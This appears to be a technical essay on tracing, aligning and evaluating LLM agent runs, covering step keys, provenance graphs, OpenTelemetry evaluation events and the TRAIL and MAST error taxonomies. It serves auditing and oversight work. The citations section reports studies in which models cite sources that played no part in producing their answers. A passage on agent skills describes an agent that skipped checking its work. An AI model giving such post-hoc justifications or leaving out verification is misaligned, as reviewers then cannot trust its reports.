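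In their running example, a Planner agent makes one model call to write a plan and sends the plan to a Coder agent, which makes a second model call to produce the answer. The handoff gets two spans, one for sending and one for receiving, because a single span would make it harder to tell whether the Coder ignored the plan or never received it. A lost message would leave a send span with no matching receive span, and a message shortened in transit would have the same message identifier in both spans but different hashes.

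Each agent has its own turn count, so the Planner and the Coder can each have a step 2. "Session" here means a single run, but OpenTelemetry uses it as a synonym for "conversation," which may span many runs.

The tool can also inject faults, such as delays, dropped messages and malformed responses. A faulty operation keeps the same type of span in the same position, with extra fields that describe the fault, so a developer can compare it with the normal run. Seyedghorban and colleagues added one second to the Planner's first model call. In the two-agent example, the run took 1.05 seconds longer on average. In ChatDev, a larger team of agents that writes software, the average increase was 48 seconds and the median was 14. They attribute this to the delay cascading through later steps. But ChatDev's models can produce different text each time, so two runs without a fault might also differ by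 many seconds. The published averages don't separate the two effects, so the ChatDev figures are weak evidence that delays spread.

### Why one sequence number is not enough

The simplest way to identify steps is to number them. ATIF does this, and NVIDIA's library checks that the numbers run from 1 without gaps. Numbering works for reading the transcript of an agent that does one thing at a time, but it causes problems for programs with a more complicated structure.

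When calls run in parallel, their step numbers depend on timing. The forty scoring calls in the placebo run start almost together, and if the tracer numbers them as they finish, the call that scores paragraph 31 might be step 12 in one run and step 38 in the next. A retry also raises the number of every call after it. In the placebo run, call 41 timed out, so the successful answer is call 42 and the verifier is call 43. Without the timeout they would be calls 41 and 42, so a chart of "call 42" over many runs would mix answers with verifications.

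Loops also shift step numbers. If an agent edits and tests a file four times in one run and five times in another, every later step number differs by the length of one round. According to Arize's *Importing ATIF trajectories*, Harbor splits the log into several files when an agent's conversation outgrows the model's context window. If numbering restarts at 1 in each file, one session can have two steps numbered 12.

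### An event, a key and an attempt

A better record has three separate fields. The event identifier is random and unique, and a span identifier will do. The logical step key is a name the developer chooses for the step's role. The attempt number starts at 1 and goes up each time the program repeats the same work after a failure. For the placebo run, with position as a provisional way to name the paragraphs, the records would look like this:

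| Event | Logical step key | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | score / paragraph 1 | 1 | 0.04 |
| … | … | … | … |
| c31 | score / paragraph 31 | 1 | 0.12 |
| … | … | … | … |
| c40 | score / paragraph 40 | 1 | 0.02 |
| b2 | keep top three | 1 | 9, 14, 22 |
| d1 | answer | 1 | Timed out |
| d2 | answer | 2 | "none" |
| e1 | verify | 1 | Approved |

The scoring calls can now finish in any order, and the verifier keeps its name after the timeout. A developer can collect every "answer" event from a thousand runs and count how many needed a second attempt and how many returned "none" on the final attempt. An evaluator's judgement should refer to the event rather than the key, since the key "answer" covers both a timeout and a completed response.

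A round of a loop is different from a retry because each round has new input. The key should therefore include the round number, as in "run tests / round 3", and the attempt number should count restarts of the same test run after a crash. The key should leave out prompt and model versions, because developers couldn't use a key that changed with every prompt edit to compare the old prompt with the new one. OpenTelemetry's conventions have no field for a logical step key on model spans, so developers have to define their own.

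### When a paragraph moves

The provisional key fails when the paper changes. Suppose the journal publishes a corrected version with a new paragraph after paragraph 5. The old paragraphs 6 to 40 each move down one place, so the sugar pill is now in paragraph 32. The developer has meanwhile rewritten the scoring prompt, and the sugar pill paragraph's score has risen from 0.12 to 0.81. But the key "score / paragraph 31" now belongs to the old paragraph 30, which scores 0.05. Comparing the runs by key would show a drop from 0.12 to 0.05, and the developer might throw away a good prompt. The same mismatch affects all 35 paragraphs that moved.

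A key made by hashing the paragraph's text would stay the same after the move, but would change if someone corrected a single typo.

Hashes also can't distinguish duplicate paragraphs. A paper may have the line "Values are means and standard deviations" under two tables. Both copies have the same hash, so their scoring calls get the same key, and a store that keeps one record per key would overwrite the first score with the second. Adding a copy number to the key fixes this. If a third copy is inserted earlier in the paper, the copy numbers shift. This is harmless if the prompt contains only the question and the paragraph, because calls with identical inputs are interchangeable, but it would matter if the prompt also included neighbouring paragraphs.

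Different texts can also share a hash. This practically never happens with the full output of a modern function such as SHA-256, but developers often shorten hashes to make them readable. Four hexadecimal characters allow 65,536 values. A paper with forty paragraphs has 780 pairs of paragraphs, so about 1.2% of such papers would contain a collision.

The third option is to name what the paragraph does, for example "describes the control treatment". This key would stay the same after both the move and the typo, but somebody has to assign it. If a model does, the key is an inferred record and may be wrong, because the model has to find the paragraph that describes the placebo, which is the task the program failed at.

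| Key based on | Paragraph inserted earlier | Typo corrected | Two identical paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Breaks | Holds | Separate keys |
| Content hash | Holds | Breaks | One key, unless it has a copy number |
| Role | Holds | Holds | Depends on who assigns it |

A mixture of identifiers is probably best for the placebo program. The stages have fixed roles that the developer already knows, so "answer" and "verify" are safe. Each scoring call can combine the role "score" with the paragraph's hash and a copy number, and keep the position in a separate field. The hash should cover only the paragraph, so that a developer comparing two prompts can find the corresponding call. A replay tool may hash the whole request instead, because it needs an identical call.

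### Aligning runs without keys

An agent's developer can't name the steps in advance, because the model chooses them. A tool that compares two runs therefore has to match their steps afterwards. Three studies from 2026 did this in different ways.

Claude Code may split one model response across several log entries, while OpenCode keeps similar information in one place. To make the logs comparable, Shu and colleagues' tool, TraceProbe, converts each one into a common step schema with fields for role, tool calls, timing, resource use and errors. It gives every step one of nine action types: file read, file write, search, command, plan, navigate, fetch, starting a sub-agent, or reasoning. It also records a target, such as a file's path within the project, so that the same file matches even if two agents worked in different folders.

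TraceProbe aligns two runs by their longest common subsequence, the longest list of actions that occur in both runs in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose one run reads file A, searches, edits A and runs the tests, while another reads A, edits A, reads file B and runs the tests. Their longest common subsequence is read A, edit A, run tests, which leaves the search and the reading of B as differences. Two actions match only if their types, targets and outcomes are compatible, so a command that failed in one run doesn't match the same command if it succeeded in the other.

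The result of aligning two runs depends on which one serves as the reference. Shu and colleagues repeated part of their analysis using the shortest successful run for each task as the reference, instead of a fixed agent's run. Their rating of how well two runs agreed on which files to work on changed in only 0.7% of comparisons, but the rating for rewrites and repeated failures changed in 22%. This kind of alignment therefore seems dependable for comparing where agents worked, but much less so for comparing how they revised their edits.

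The common schema also lets one rule apply to every agent. For example, Shu and colleagues defined a search loop as ten or more reads or searches in a row with no edit or test between them. Search loops occurred in 56% of failed runs and 41% of successful ones, although harder tasks produce both more searching and more failures.

In *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) study how a "skill", a short document of instructions for a particular kind of work, changes what an agent does. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 49 programming tasks, once with the skill and once without it. Their method divides each run into phases, such as implementation and debugging, and aligns the phases of the two runs by type. Within each pair of phases, it matches passages of stated reasoning that share enough distinctive words, then compares the actions that follow. To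 display the two runs side by side, the method shortens each tool call to a standard signature, such as "Write:test_scripts.bats" or "Bash:python", and compares the two lists with an ordinary text-comparison algorithm. The signatures hide harmless differences in wording, but "Bash:python" could stand for either a test or a script that deletes files.

The skills raised the average pass rate by just 0.3 percentage points, yet Zhou and colleagues found 696 differences in behaviour. They found 112 of these through an extra search for files that only the agent with the skill had written. Matching pairs of actions would have missed them. It is hard to say how many of the 696 differences the skills caused, because the study counts chance differences between runs as effects of the skill and, with only one run per condition, can't estimate how large those chance differences are.

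The extra search also misses steps that the agent leaves out. On one task, the skill's instructions ended with committing and documenting the work, and the agent stopped there. Without the skill, it went on to check its work. The pass rate was 100% without the skill and 80% with it, but none of the study's five categories of skill influence applied. Omissions are hard to find in any trace because a step that never happened has no event identifier. With a logical step key, a developer can search for runs in which "verify" is absent.

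*AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) used the simplest alignment, pairing steps by their number. It reworded or reformatted questions without changing the correct answer and measured how often a model's answer changed. Paraphrases and synonyms changed the answer about 20 percentage points more often than changes to layout, order or irrelevant text. In 1,800 runs of another model, the first action was equally stable under both kinds of edit, but from step 2 onwards paraphrases and synonyms moved the model's stated thoughts further from the original than the other edits did.

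Pairing steps by number has the same flaw as the position key for paragraphs. If the reworded question leads the model to add one step early on, every later pair will match steps from different parts of the work, and the thoughts will look less similar even if the model repeated them word for word. This may explain some of the drift that Zhang and Guo found. Their other measure, the number of steps affected after the runs first diverge, is less prone to this error because a step can match any of the later steps in the original run.

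That measure still depends on the rule for deciding when two steps match. On grade-school maths problems, Zhang and Guo found that paraphrases and synonyms affected 0.38 more steps than the other edits when a match required identical text. When they accepted steps with similar words, the gap was 0.66 steps under their loosest threshold and 0.24 under their strictest, where it was no longer statistically significant. An alignment is inferred, even when a fixed rule produces it. A tool that stores one should therefore also store the rule and threshold, and keep all three separate from the identifiers that the runtime wrote.

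## What a link between two steps means

An alignment connects steps in different runs, but to explain a single run, a developer has to connect steps within it. A line between two steps on a diagram can mean several things. A line from call 31 to call 42 of the placebo run might mean only that call 31 came first, or that call 31's low score led to the answer "none". The second claim is much stronger and needs different evidence. If a tool draws both as the same arrow, readers will tend to assume the stronger claim.

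### Five claims and how to test them

| Claim about A and B | Test |
|---|---|
| A came before B | Compare their times |
| B used A's output | Check whether the runtime passed A's output to B |
| B's content comes from A's | Look for copying, summary, translation or calculation |
| A changed B | Remove or alter A, run B again and compare |
| A is good evidence for B | Have someone read only the two texts and judge |

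The order of two steps shows very little about whether one affected the other. Call 30 may finish before call 31, but they score different paragraphs and neither receives the other's output. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), which traces the damage a wrong memory does to an agent's later steps, ignores links that record only order, because following them would make every later step look affected by the wrong memory.

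A program can also have an earlier text that a later step doesn't use. The program had paragraph 31 from the start, but the sorting code left it out, so call 42 never used it.

Call 42 used paragraph 22, which reports that control patients had fewer headaches, but no part of the answer comes from that paragraph. The word "none" comes from the instructions.

Paragraph 22 may not have changed the answer either. If the developer removes it and the model still replies "none" every time, call 42 used the paragraph but didn't depend on it. By contrast, the timeout in call 41 produced no output for call 42 to use, but call 42 would not have happened without it. "Replaying a run to test what made the difference" covers how to run such tests.

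A step can also change a decision without providing good evidence for it. Suppose the developer installs a stricter verifier, which refers doubtful answers to a person and can look up the trial in a public registry. The registry's field for the control treatment is blank, and the verifier approves "none". When the developer repeats the call several times without the registry's reply, the verifier refers the answer to a person each time. So the blank field changed the decision, but it is poor evidence that the trial had no placebo, because whoever registered the trial may have left that information out.

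### The W3C PROV model

Provenance is the history of how something came to exist. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) provides a general vocabulary for it, which works for weather reports and paintings as well as software. It has three basic types:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea.
- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities.
- An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software with some responsibility for an activity or entity.

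In the placebo run, paragraph 31 and its score are entities and call 31 is an activity. The agents might include the medical reviewer and the company that operates the program. "Agent" is therefore broader here than a program in which the model chooses the next step.

The main relations connect an activity to an entity it "used", an entity to the activity it "wasGeneratedBy", and an entity to another that it "wasDerivedFrom". W3C distinguishes use from derivation. For example, if a painter mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas, the activity used the paint and produced the painting, but the painting doesn't derive from that paint.

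A fourth relation, "wasInformedBy", connects two activities when one used something the other generated. W3C warns that this relation isn't transitive. Suppose a Planner agent sends a plan to a Coder and only afterwards reads a message from a Tester. If the trace records all of the Planner's work as one activity, a developer who follows the links would find a path from the Tester through the Planner to the Coder, even though no information from the Tester reached the Coder. Recording the Planner's steps as separate activities removes this error.

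PROV covers use and derivation well, but it is weaker on the last two claims in the table. Under W3C's rules, using something counts as being influenced by it, so the unused paint counts as having influenced the painter's activity. PROV also has no relation for one text being good evidence for another. It does let people group links into a "bundle" and record who supplied them, which helps when two accounts of the same event disagree.

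### Nine relations in four families

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) reviews 71 works and adapts PROV to language model agents. It first separates artifacts from occurrences. An artifact, such as a paragraph or an answer, has content that a reader can compare with other content. An occurrence, such as a model call, has an actor and a time interval. An ordinary log entry mixes the two. The full record of call 42, for example, contains both the call's start time and the word "none". The survey's graph has separate nodes for the call and the answer because they can have different faults, such as a slow call or a false answer.

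The nine relations fall into four families, according to the kind of evidence that establishes them.

| Family | Relation | When it holds | Possible origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic support | Support | One text, taken as true, gives enough reason to accept a claim or take a step | Inferred, declared |
| | Contradict | Two texts can't both be true | Inferred, declared |
| | Invalidate | Newer evidence, at least as authoritative, makes a claim, memory or step unusable | Inferred, declared |
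| Content derivation | Derive | One text is a transformation of another | Inferred, declared |
| Causal dependence | Trigger | The step would not have happened otherwise | Instrumented, inferred |
| | Depend-on | The step would have had different inputs or behaved differently | Inferred |
| Procedural dependence | Use | The runtime gave the artifact to the step | Instrumented |
| | Generate | The step produced the artifact | Instrumented |
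| | Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | Instrumented, inferred |

Time order isn't on the list, because the timestamps already contain it.

The last column describes how a link got into the record. As with the record of a step, instrumented links come from the runtime and declared links come from the agent itself. A person or a model adds inferred links afterwards, by judging the record or by experiment. A fourth label, "derived", is for links that software computes from the rest of the graph. The terms aren't standard yet. *GRADE* (2026), another scheme for agent graphs, uses "declared" for reads and writes captured by extra logging, which Wang and colleagues would call "instrumented".

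According to Wang and colleagues, more detailed logging can't turn an inferred relation into an instrumented one. A developer could log every token of call 42 and still not know whether paragraph 22 made a difference, or whether the paragraphs justified the answer.

### Citations

Suppose call 42 had replied "none" and cited paragraph 9. The trace would prove that the model wrote the citation, but the link from paragraph 9 to the answer would still be declared, because it comes from the model's own output.

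The citation could fail in two ways. Paragraph 9 might not support the answer, which anyone can check by reading it. Or it might support the answer, but the model got the answer elsewhere, perhaps from its training data, and then cited a passage that matched. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that such a citation can be correct even though the document played no part in producing the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) tested for this by inserting a statement the model had already made into random documents. The model then cited those documents in 116 of 936 cases, or 12%. The test assumes that these citations were justifications added after the fact, which is plausible but not certain. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) found that about one in seven citations was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia, and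 that rewarding models for correct answers didn't reduce the rate.

Wang and colleagues store a citation as a declared support link and a judge's verdict as a separate, inferred one. A tool that stores both simply as "support" can't detect citation errors, where a declared link has no matching inferred link, or missing citations, where the model didn't cite a source that the judge found to support its claim.

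### The placebo run as a graph

Here is the run with the stricter verifier. An arrow into a step is a use link, an arrow out of a step is a generate link, and the double arrow is a trigger. All of these links are instrumented. The trigger is instrumented because the program's own retry rule started call 42.

```
paragraph 31          -> call 31        -> score 0.12
39 other paragraphs   -> 39 other calls -> 39 scores
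all 40 scores         -> keep top three -> list 9, 14, 22

instructions, list,
paragraphs 9, 14, 22  -> call 41 (timed out)
call 41               => call 42
instructions, list,
paragraphs 9, 14, 22  -> call 42        -> "none"

trial number          -> registry call  -> blank field
"none", blank field,
paragraphs 9, 14, 22  -> verifier       -> "approved"
```

The verifier also writes a note that the registry confirms the answer. The links below need a judgement or come from that note.

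| Link | Relation | Origin | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| "None" repeats a word in the instructions | Derive | Inferred | Comparing the texts |
| Call 42's input depended on the score of 0.12 | Depend-on | Inferred | Reading the sorting code |
| The verifier depended on the blank field | Depend-on | Inferred | Repeating the call without it |
| Paragraph 31 conflicts with the final answer | Contradict | Inferred | Reading both |
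| The blank field supports the final answer | Support | Declared | The verifier's note |

We can establish the second link without running the model again, because any score above 0.69 would have put paragraph 31 in call 42's prompt. Finding out whether the model would then have answered "sugar pill" requires a new call.

The table has no inferred support link from paragraphs 9, 14 and 22 to "none", and two careful annotators might disagree about whether to add one, because "none" can be read as two different claims. In call 42, it meant that the three paragraphs named no placebo, which they fully support. The medical reviewer took it to mean that the trial used no placebo, and the paragraphs are hardly evidence of that. An annotator should write out the claim as a full sentence before judging what supports it.

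Wang and colleagues also define a smaller graph for checking evidence. It keeps the semantic and derivation links and drops the causal and procedural ones. It also adds a "candidate" link from an artifact to a claim when the artifact's content could have reached the claim but nobody has yet checked the claim against the artifact. All forty paragraphs would get a candidate link to "none", because the sorting code used every paragraph's score. Those links would be correct, but anyone checking the answer would still have to read all forty paragraphs.

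### LEDGER and AgentTrails

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that builds a graph of claims and evidence from a session of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Ordinary code copies the session transcript unchanged and sorts its rows into "Trace Records", such as messages, tool calls and results. It lists any rows it can't interpret instead of dropping them. A language model, the "tracer agent", then groups the records into units of work and those units into phases, such as inspection or validation, and draws links between them.

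Each link has one of six types: `frames`, `uses`, `produces`, `informs`, `checked_by` or `supports`. A person reviewing the session can start from the agent's final claim, follow a `supports` link to a table or test result, and open the original record behind it.

Everything above the Trace Records is the tracer agent's interpretation, including "uses" and "produces" links. A runtime could have logged these two, but the tracer agent works them out from the text of commands. "Informs" means that one result shaped a later action. The tracer agent decides this by reading, without re-running anything, so the link is much weaker evidence of influence than an experiment would be.

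Kim and colleagues evaluated LEDGER with two case studies. In the first, Codex analysed hourly air-quality data. Its first script failed because an optional library was missing, and the graph connected the failure to the repair, the successful second attempt, and the tables and plot behind the final report. In the second, Codex added a shortest-path function to NetworkX, a Python library. After the function passed its tests, Codex checked how similar functions handled missing nodes and added a guard with its own test. The finished code and Codex's closing message didn't separate these stages, but the graph showed which test covered which behaviour.

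The examples suggest that the display is useful, but they don't measure how many links are right or whether people find errors faster with the graph than with a plain log. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the tracer agent's choices can be "incomplete, unstable, or wrong", and they propose rebuilding the graph of the same session several times to see whether it changes.

*AGENTTRAILS* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) builds graphs from finished logs, so the original program needs no special instrumentation. The system first looks for exact matches, such as a filename that appears in both one tool's output and a later call's arguments. It stores weaker matches, such as shared column names, as candidates. A language model can then propose edits, and the system accepts only those that refer to existing nodes and respect time order. The graph distinguishes the three kinds of link.

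An exact match can still mislead. If the user's task description included the filename, both calls may have taken it from there. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) builds similar graphs to train agents that work in a terminal, and it ignores matches on values from the task description for this reason.

AgentTrails can also join the graphs of several runs. It summarises each tool call by features such as the tool's name, its inputs and outputs, its neighbours in the graph and the original sources of its data. The similarity of two calls is a weighted average,

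S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ

where each s compares one feature on a scale from 0 to 1 and the weights add up to 1. Similar calls become one node in the joined graph, and each link shows how many runs contained it. A link that occurs in nine runs out of ten is probably part of the normal procedure, while one that occurs once may be a detour. In the placebo program, the forty scoring calls would probably merge into a single node. This would help a developer compare runs, but call 31 would be harder to find.

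The evaluation of AgentTrails is also preliminary. In a physics task, the graph showed several independent quantities feeding into one constant, which fed two further calculations. In a gene analysis, the highest-scoring run took a direct path, while the next two made extra calls. Wu and colleagues have annotated 234 links in ten traces by hand. They call the first results promising but give no accuracy figures, and they haven't yet tuned the similarity weights.

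### Are typed graphs worth the trouble?

Some relations take much more work to record than others. The program's own code can write all of the roughly 130 use and generate links in the original placebo run without anyone making a judgement, which partly answers the objection that recording links takes too much work. A sceptic could also object that an annotator's mistake looks like a fact once it is drawn as an arrow on a diagram.

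Useful links are harder to identify in agent runs. If an agent resends its whole conversation with every call, each step uses all the earlier ones, so a run of 200 steps has 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 links. All of these links are correct, but hardly any are useful, so they need pruning, which introduces errors. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) has a model keep a link only if the later round uses a specific fact that first appeared in the earlier round and was not available from any other round. Read literally, this rule creates no link for a fact that two earlier rounds both found.

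*SearchAtlas* (2026) measured such errors in graphs of search agents' work. Graphs built by four models matched human-checked ones with F1 scores between 0.81 and 0.86. F1 combines the share of drawn links that are correct with the share of correct links that the model drew. If 84% of drawn links are correct and errors are independent, all five links in a path will be correct about 42% of the time (0.84⁵ ≈ 0.42). An auditor who follows a claim back through five links should check each one against the underlying record.

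Imperfect graphs can still help developers. In *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (2026), an automated system for improving agents used a graph of the dependencies between their components. The weakest model's graph kept the main dependencies and added about 10% spurious ones. Without a graph, the system's changes did not improve the agent's performance. But the graph described the agent's code and configuration rather than a particular run. A developer looking for improvements can also tolerate more errors than an auditor deciding which step to blame.

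It is also hard to tell how accurate a full typed graph would be, because none of the benchmarks Wang and colleagues catalogued labels more than two of their nine relations.

The objection therefore seems right about drawing all nine relations for every run, but it is much weaker against recording "use" and "generate" links automatically and adding the others when somebody has a question. When the medical reviewer complains about the sugar pill, someone can start by adding one "contradict" link from paragraph 31 to the answer, then follow the automatically recorded links from that paragraph to its score and the sorting code. Wang and colleagues similarly advise that auditable agents keep logging at the level of steps, with the remaining budget spent on the ability to re-run those steps and on clear rules for annotators. As with an alignment, a tool should store the rule behind each inferred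 link and the name of the person or model that added it.

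## What an evaluator should report

An evaluator is any code, person or model that judges a step or a run. The verifier in the placebo program is an evaluator. When it approves the answer "none", the trace stores its verdict only as the word "approved", so a reader can't tell what the verifier checked, or that it received only three of the paper's forty paragraphs.

### Checks during the run and evaluations afterwards

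The verifier runs inside the program, so its result can change what happens next. If it had rejected "none", the program could have searched more paragraphs or referred the answer to a person. An evaluation added after the run, such as a colleague marking the answer wrong a week later, does not affect what the medical reviewer received.

A trace should record whether a judgement was made inside the program or after the run, because only the first kind can help explain the run. The verifier's approval is part of the reason the reviewer received "none", while the colleague's verdict, however accurate, came too late to affect what the reviewer received. A check inside the program is also a step with its own input and output (event e1 in the placebo run), so other evaluators can judge it.

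Evaluations made after a run usually have better evidence than checks made during it. A check during the run has to finish while the user waits, and it can use only what the program has found so far. A later evaluator can read the whole trace, compare the answer with a known correct one, or start from the reviewer's complaint. A developer may use the same model and prompt for both jobs, so the record needs an explicit field for the evaluator's role.

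### Code, people and models

Code is the best evaluator for anything a fixed rule can decide. In the placebo program, it could check that all forty paragraphs have a score and that the answer isn't empty. It gives the same result every time and uses almost no compute. But a rule that searches for the word "placebo" would miss the sugar pill in paragraph 31, and it is hard to write a rule that covers every way of describing a control treatment.

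People can find the errors in agents' traces, but slowly. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had people with software expertise label them, which took 30 to 40 minutes per trace. Four rounds of checking brought the total to almost two hours per trace. At that rate, one person would need about a year of full-time work to label and check a thousand traces.

Models annotate runs much faster than people do. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for labelling steps in which a model annotates a run in three to five seconds, for a fraction of a cent per call. The model answers the same questions as the human annotator, and the tool records who gave each answer. A model's suggestion never overwrites a person's decision, and the tool treats an edited suggestion as the person's own. But a person who reads the model's answer first may be swayed by it, so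 agreement between the two is more informative if they worked separately.

### OpenTelemetry's evaluation event

OpenTelemetry added a standard record for evaluators' results in version 1.38 of its conventions, according to Greptime. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines these fields, shown here with invented values for the placebo verifier.

| Field | Requirement | Value |
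|---|---|---|
| Name of the evaluation | Required | "Answer correctness" |
| Score | Required if applicable | 1 |
| Label | Required if applicable | "pass" |
| Explanation | Recommended | "The answer is correct." |
| Error type | Required after an error | Empty |
| Response identifier | Recommended when available | The identifier of call 42's response |

The name refers to what the evaluator measures, not to the evaluator. The label expresses the score in words, and the explanation is free text from the evaluator. The error type records a failure of the evaluation itself, such as a timeout, not a bad answer.

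The event's parent should be the span of the judged operation. For the verifier's judgement, that is d2, the span of call 42. If the span identifier isn't available, the evaluator can give the response identifier instead. This works only for completed model calls, so it couldn't identify the code that keeps the top three paragraphs.

The score is the field most likely to mislead. OpenTelemetry warns that a 1 could mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another. A 1 is the best score on a scale from 0 to 1 but the worst on the five-point scales in *TRAIL*. In an evaluation that counts invented facts, a 1 means there was one. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience V1BETA API* codes an evaluation's outcome as 1 for a pass, 2 for a fail and 0 for unspecified, so failures would raise the average if those codes were averaged as scores.

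A human reader can resolve this from the label, but evaluators can choose their own labels. OpenTelemetry's examples include "relevant", "correct" and "pass". Software that counts failures across twenty different evaluations would need a list of every label that means a failure.

A separate outcome field with a short, fixed list of values would solve the problem, and Google Cloud already has a simple version. A proposed extension to OpenTelemetry's conventions went partly in this direction. It would record whether a judgement came before or after execution, and which path the program then took, such as "allow", "block" or "escalate". This would help to separate checks from later evaluations, but the path doesn't always match the verdict, because a program can let through an answer that failed a check.

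OpenTelemetry doesn't seem to have adopted either kind of field. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists only a name, score, label and explanation for evaluations. In August, Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) described the version in the new repository, which had a score, label, explanation and link to the response, but no outcome. Wang also stresses that the event only carries a result and that the judging happens elsewhere.

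### Fields for a fuller output

OpenTelemetry's evaluation event has no fields for the evaluator's version or the evidence available to it. Adding these and a few other fields would make the output more useful.

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Target | Which event, group of steps or run does the judgement concern? |
| Role | Could the verdict change the run? |
| Criterion and version | What rule did the evaluator apply? |
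| Status | Did the evaluator finish? |
| Verdict | Pass, fail or could not judge? |
| Severity | How much does the error matter? |
| Evidence | Which steps, and which words in them, support the verdict? |
| Confidence | How often are verdicts like this one right? |
| Evaluator and version | Which code, person, or model and prompt produced it? |
| Material received | What did the evaluator have, and what was missing? |

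The criterion needs a version because changing it can look like a change in the program. If the developer replaces "the chosen paragraphs support the answer" with "the paper supports the answer", the pass rate may fall even though the program is the same. Switching judge models can have a similar effect, as the title of *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) suggests.

Severity and confidence are easy to confuse, but an evaluator can be certain about a minor error, such as a misplaced comma, and unsure about a serious one, such as a dangerous dose. A confidence of 0.9 is useful only if someone has checked that about nine in ten such verdicts are right. There is little published evidence that evaluators meet this standard. A large study of model judges, discussed below, didn't measure calibration because most providers don't expose the necessary probabilities. Until someone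 has checked, the confidence field should be marked as uncalibrated or left empty.

"Failed", "could not judge" and "the evaluator crashed" need different values. Suppose an evaluator processes 1,000 runs, of which 900 pass and 40 fail. It can't judge another 30 because evidence is missing, and it crashes on the remaining 30. If the developer counts only definite verdicts, the pass rate is 900 out of 940, or 96%. If everything else counts as a failure, it is 90%. If the tool stored a zero for all 100 runs that didn't pass, nobody could tell these cases apart or work out which figure to use.

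Leaving out the runs on which the evaluator crashes can also bias the result. Three of the eight models that Deshpande and colleagues tested could not fit the benchmark's programming traces into their context windows. An evaluator with this limit would skip the longest runs, which probably have more errors than average.

### The placebo verifier in weak and strong form

In its weak form, the verifier's output looks like this:

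```
name           answer correctness
score          1
explanation    The answer is correct.
```

This would be a valid OpenTelemetry event if the label didn't apply. The strong form judges the two readings of "none" separately:

```
target         event d2, output "none"
role           check during the run
evaluator      model-a-2026-10-01, verify-prompt 4
received       question, answer, paragraphs 9, 14, 22
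not received   37 other paragraphs
status         finished
confidence     uncalibrated

criterion 1    chosen paragraphs support answer, version 2
claim          paragraphs 9, 14 and 22 name no placebo
verdict        pass
evidence       d2, input: all three paragraphs

criterion 2    answer is true of the trial, version 1
claim          the trial used no placebo
verdict        could not judge
evidence       b2, output: kept 3 of 40 paragraphs
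severity       high if the claim is false
```

The runtime can fill in the target, the evaluator's version and the list of paragraphs, so a reader doesn't have to rely on the model for those. The model supplies the verdicts and points to the evidence.

The strong form doesn't find the sugar pill, but it would give the program a reason to search the remaining paragraphs or to warn the reviewer that it had found no placebo after reading only three of the forty paragraphs. A verifier with only three paragraphs wouldn't have to answer "could not judge" almost every time, because a single paragraph about a sugar pill is enough to support the answer "sugar pill". Only a negative answer such as "none" depends on the unread paragraphs.

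After the reviewer complains, a colleague who has the full paper can add a second judgement. Its target is event c31, its criterion is whether the score reflects the paragraph's relevance, and its verdict is "fail". The evidence is the sentence about the sugar pill in the call's input and the score of 0.12 in its output. Both judgements should stay in the record, since the verifier's approval is part of what happened.

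### Naming the error with TRAIL and MAST

A "fail" verdict is more useful if it includes the type of error, because a developer can then count how often each type occurs. Two sets of error categories from 2025 are now common reference points.

Deshpande and colleagues divide errors into three groups. Reasoning errors include invented facts, poor information retrieval and badly formatted output. System execution errors include timeouts and missing permissions. Planning and coordination errors include forgotten context and needlessly repeated tool calls. Four annotators applied these categories to 148 traces of agents that either searched the web to answer questions or fixed software bugs. They found 841 errors in 575 of the traces' 1,987 spans.

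Each annotation has a category, the span's identifier, a quotation as evidence, a description, and an impact level of low, medium or high. These cover several fields in the table above. Formatting mistakes and ignored instructions made up 42% of the errors, partly because the researchers gave the programming agent extra constraints, such as limits on output length, to provoke mistakes.

Deshpande and colleagues report high agreement between annotators, based on reviewers changing only 5% to 6% of the spans they checked. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the reviewers checked existing labels instead of making their own. About 70% of spans also contain no error, so most were easy to leave unchanged. If all the changes fell on spans with errors, the reviewers revised roughly one in six of those.

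In 2025, the best model on these traces, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the category and the location right for only 18% of errors in the web searches and 5% in the programming tasks, or about 11% overall. Scores were lower on longer traces. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) still cites 11% as the best result, but that figure comes from a model several generations old, and current models would probably do much better. "Finding the step that caused a failure by reading the trace" covers the harder task of identifying the decisive step.

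The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), by Mert Cemri and colleagues, classifies failures in teams of agents. Experts built the categories from traces they read, and a model then labelled many more traces, according to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026). MAST has 14 failure modes in three categories, which *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) summarises as system design issues (such as breaking the task's specification), misalignment between agents (such as ignoring another agent's input), and faulty verification. The data now include 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026).

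*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the three categories accounted for 42%, 37% and 21% of failures in an earlier set of just over 200 traces. Such shares depend on the systems and on the judge. The model that labelled the larger collection may miss some kinds of failure more often than others, and the counts would then understate those kinds.

The choice of categories also affects which step an evaluator blames. MAST has a mode called "incorrect verification", which fits the placebo verifier well. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applied MAST to its own agents, assigned 9.1% of failures to that mode. But none of MAST's modes clearly fits the low score for paragraph 31, whereas TRAIL's "poor information retrieval" comes fairly close. An evaluator using only MAST might therefore report the verifier and leave out the scoring call.

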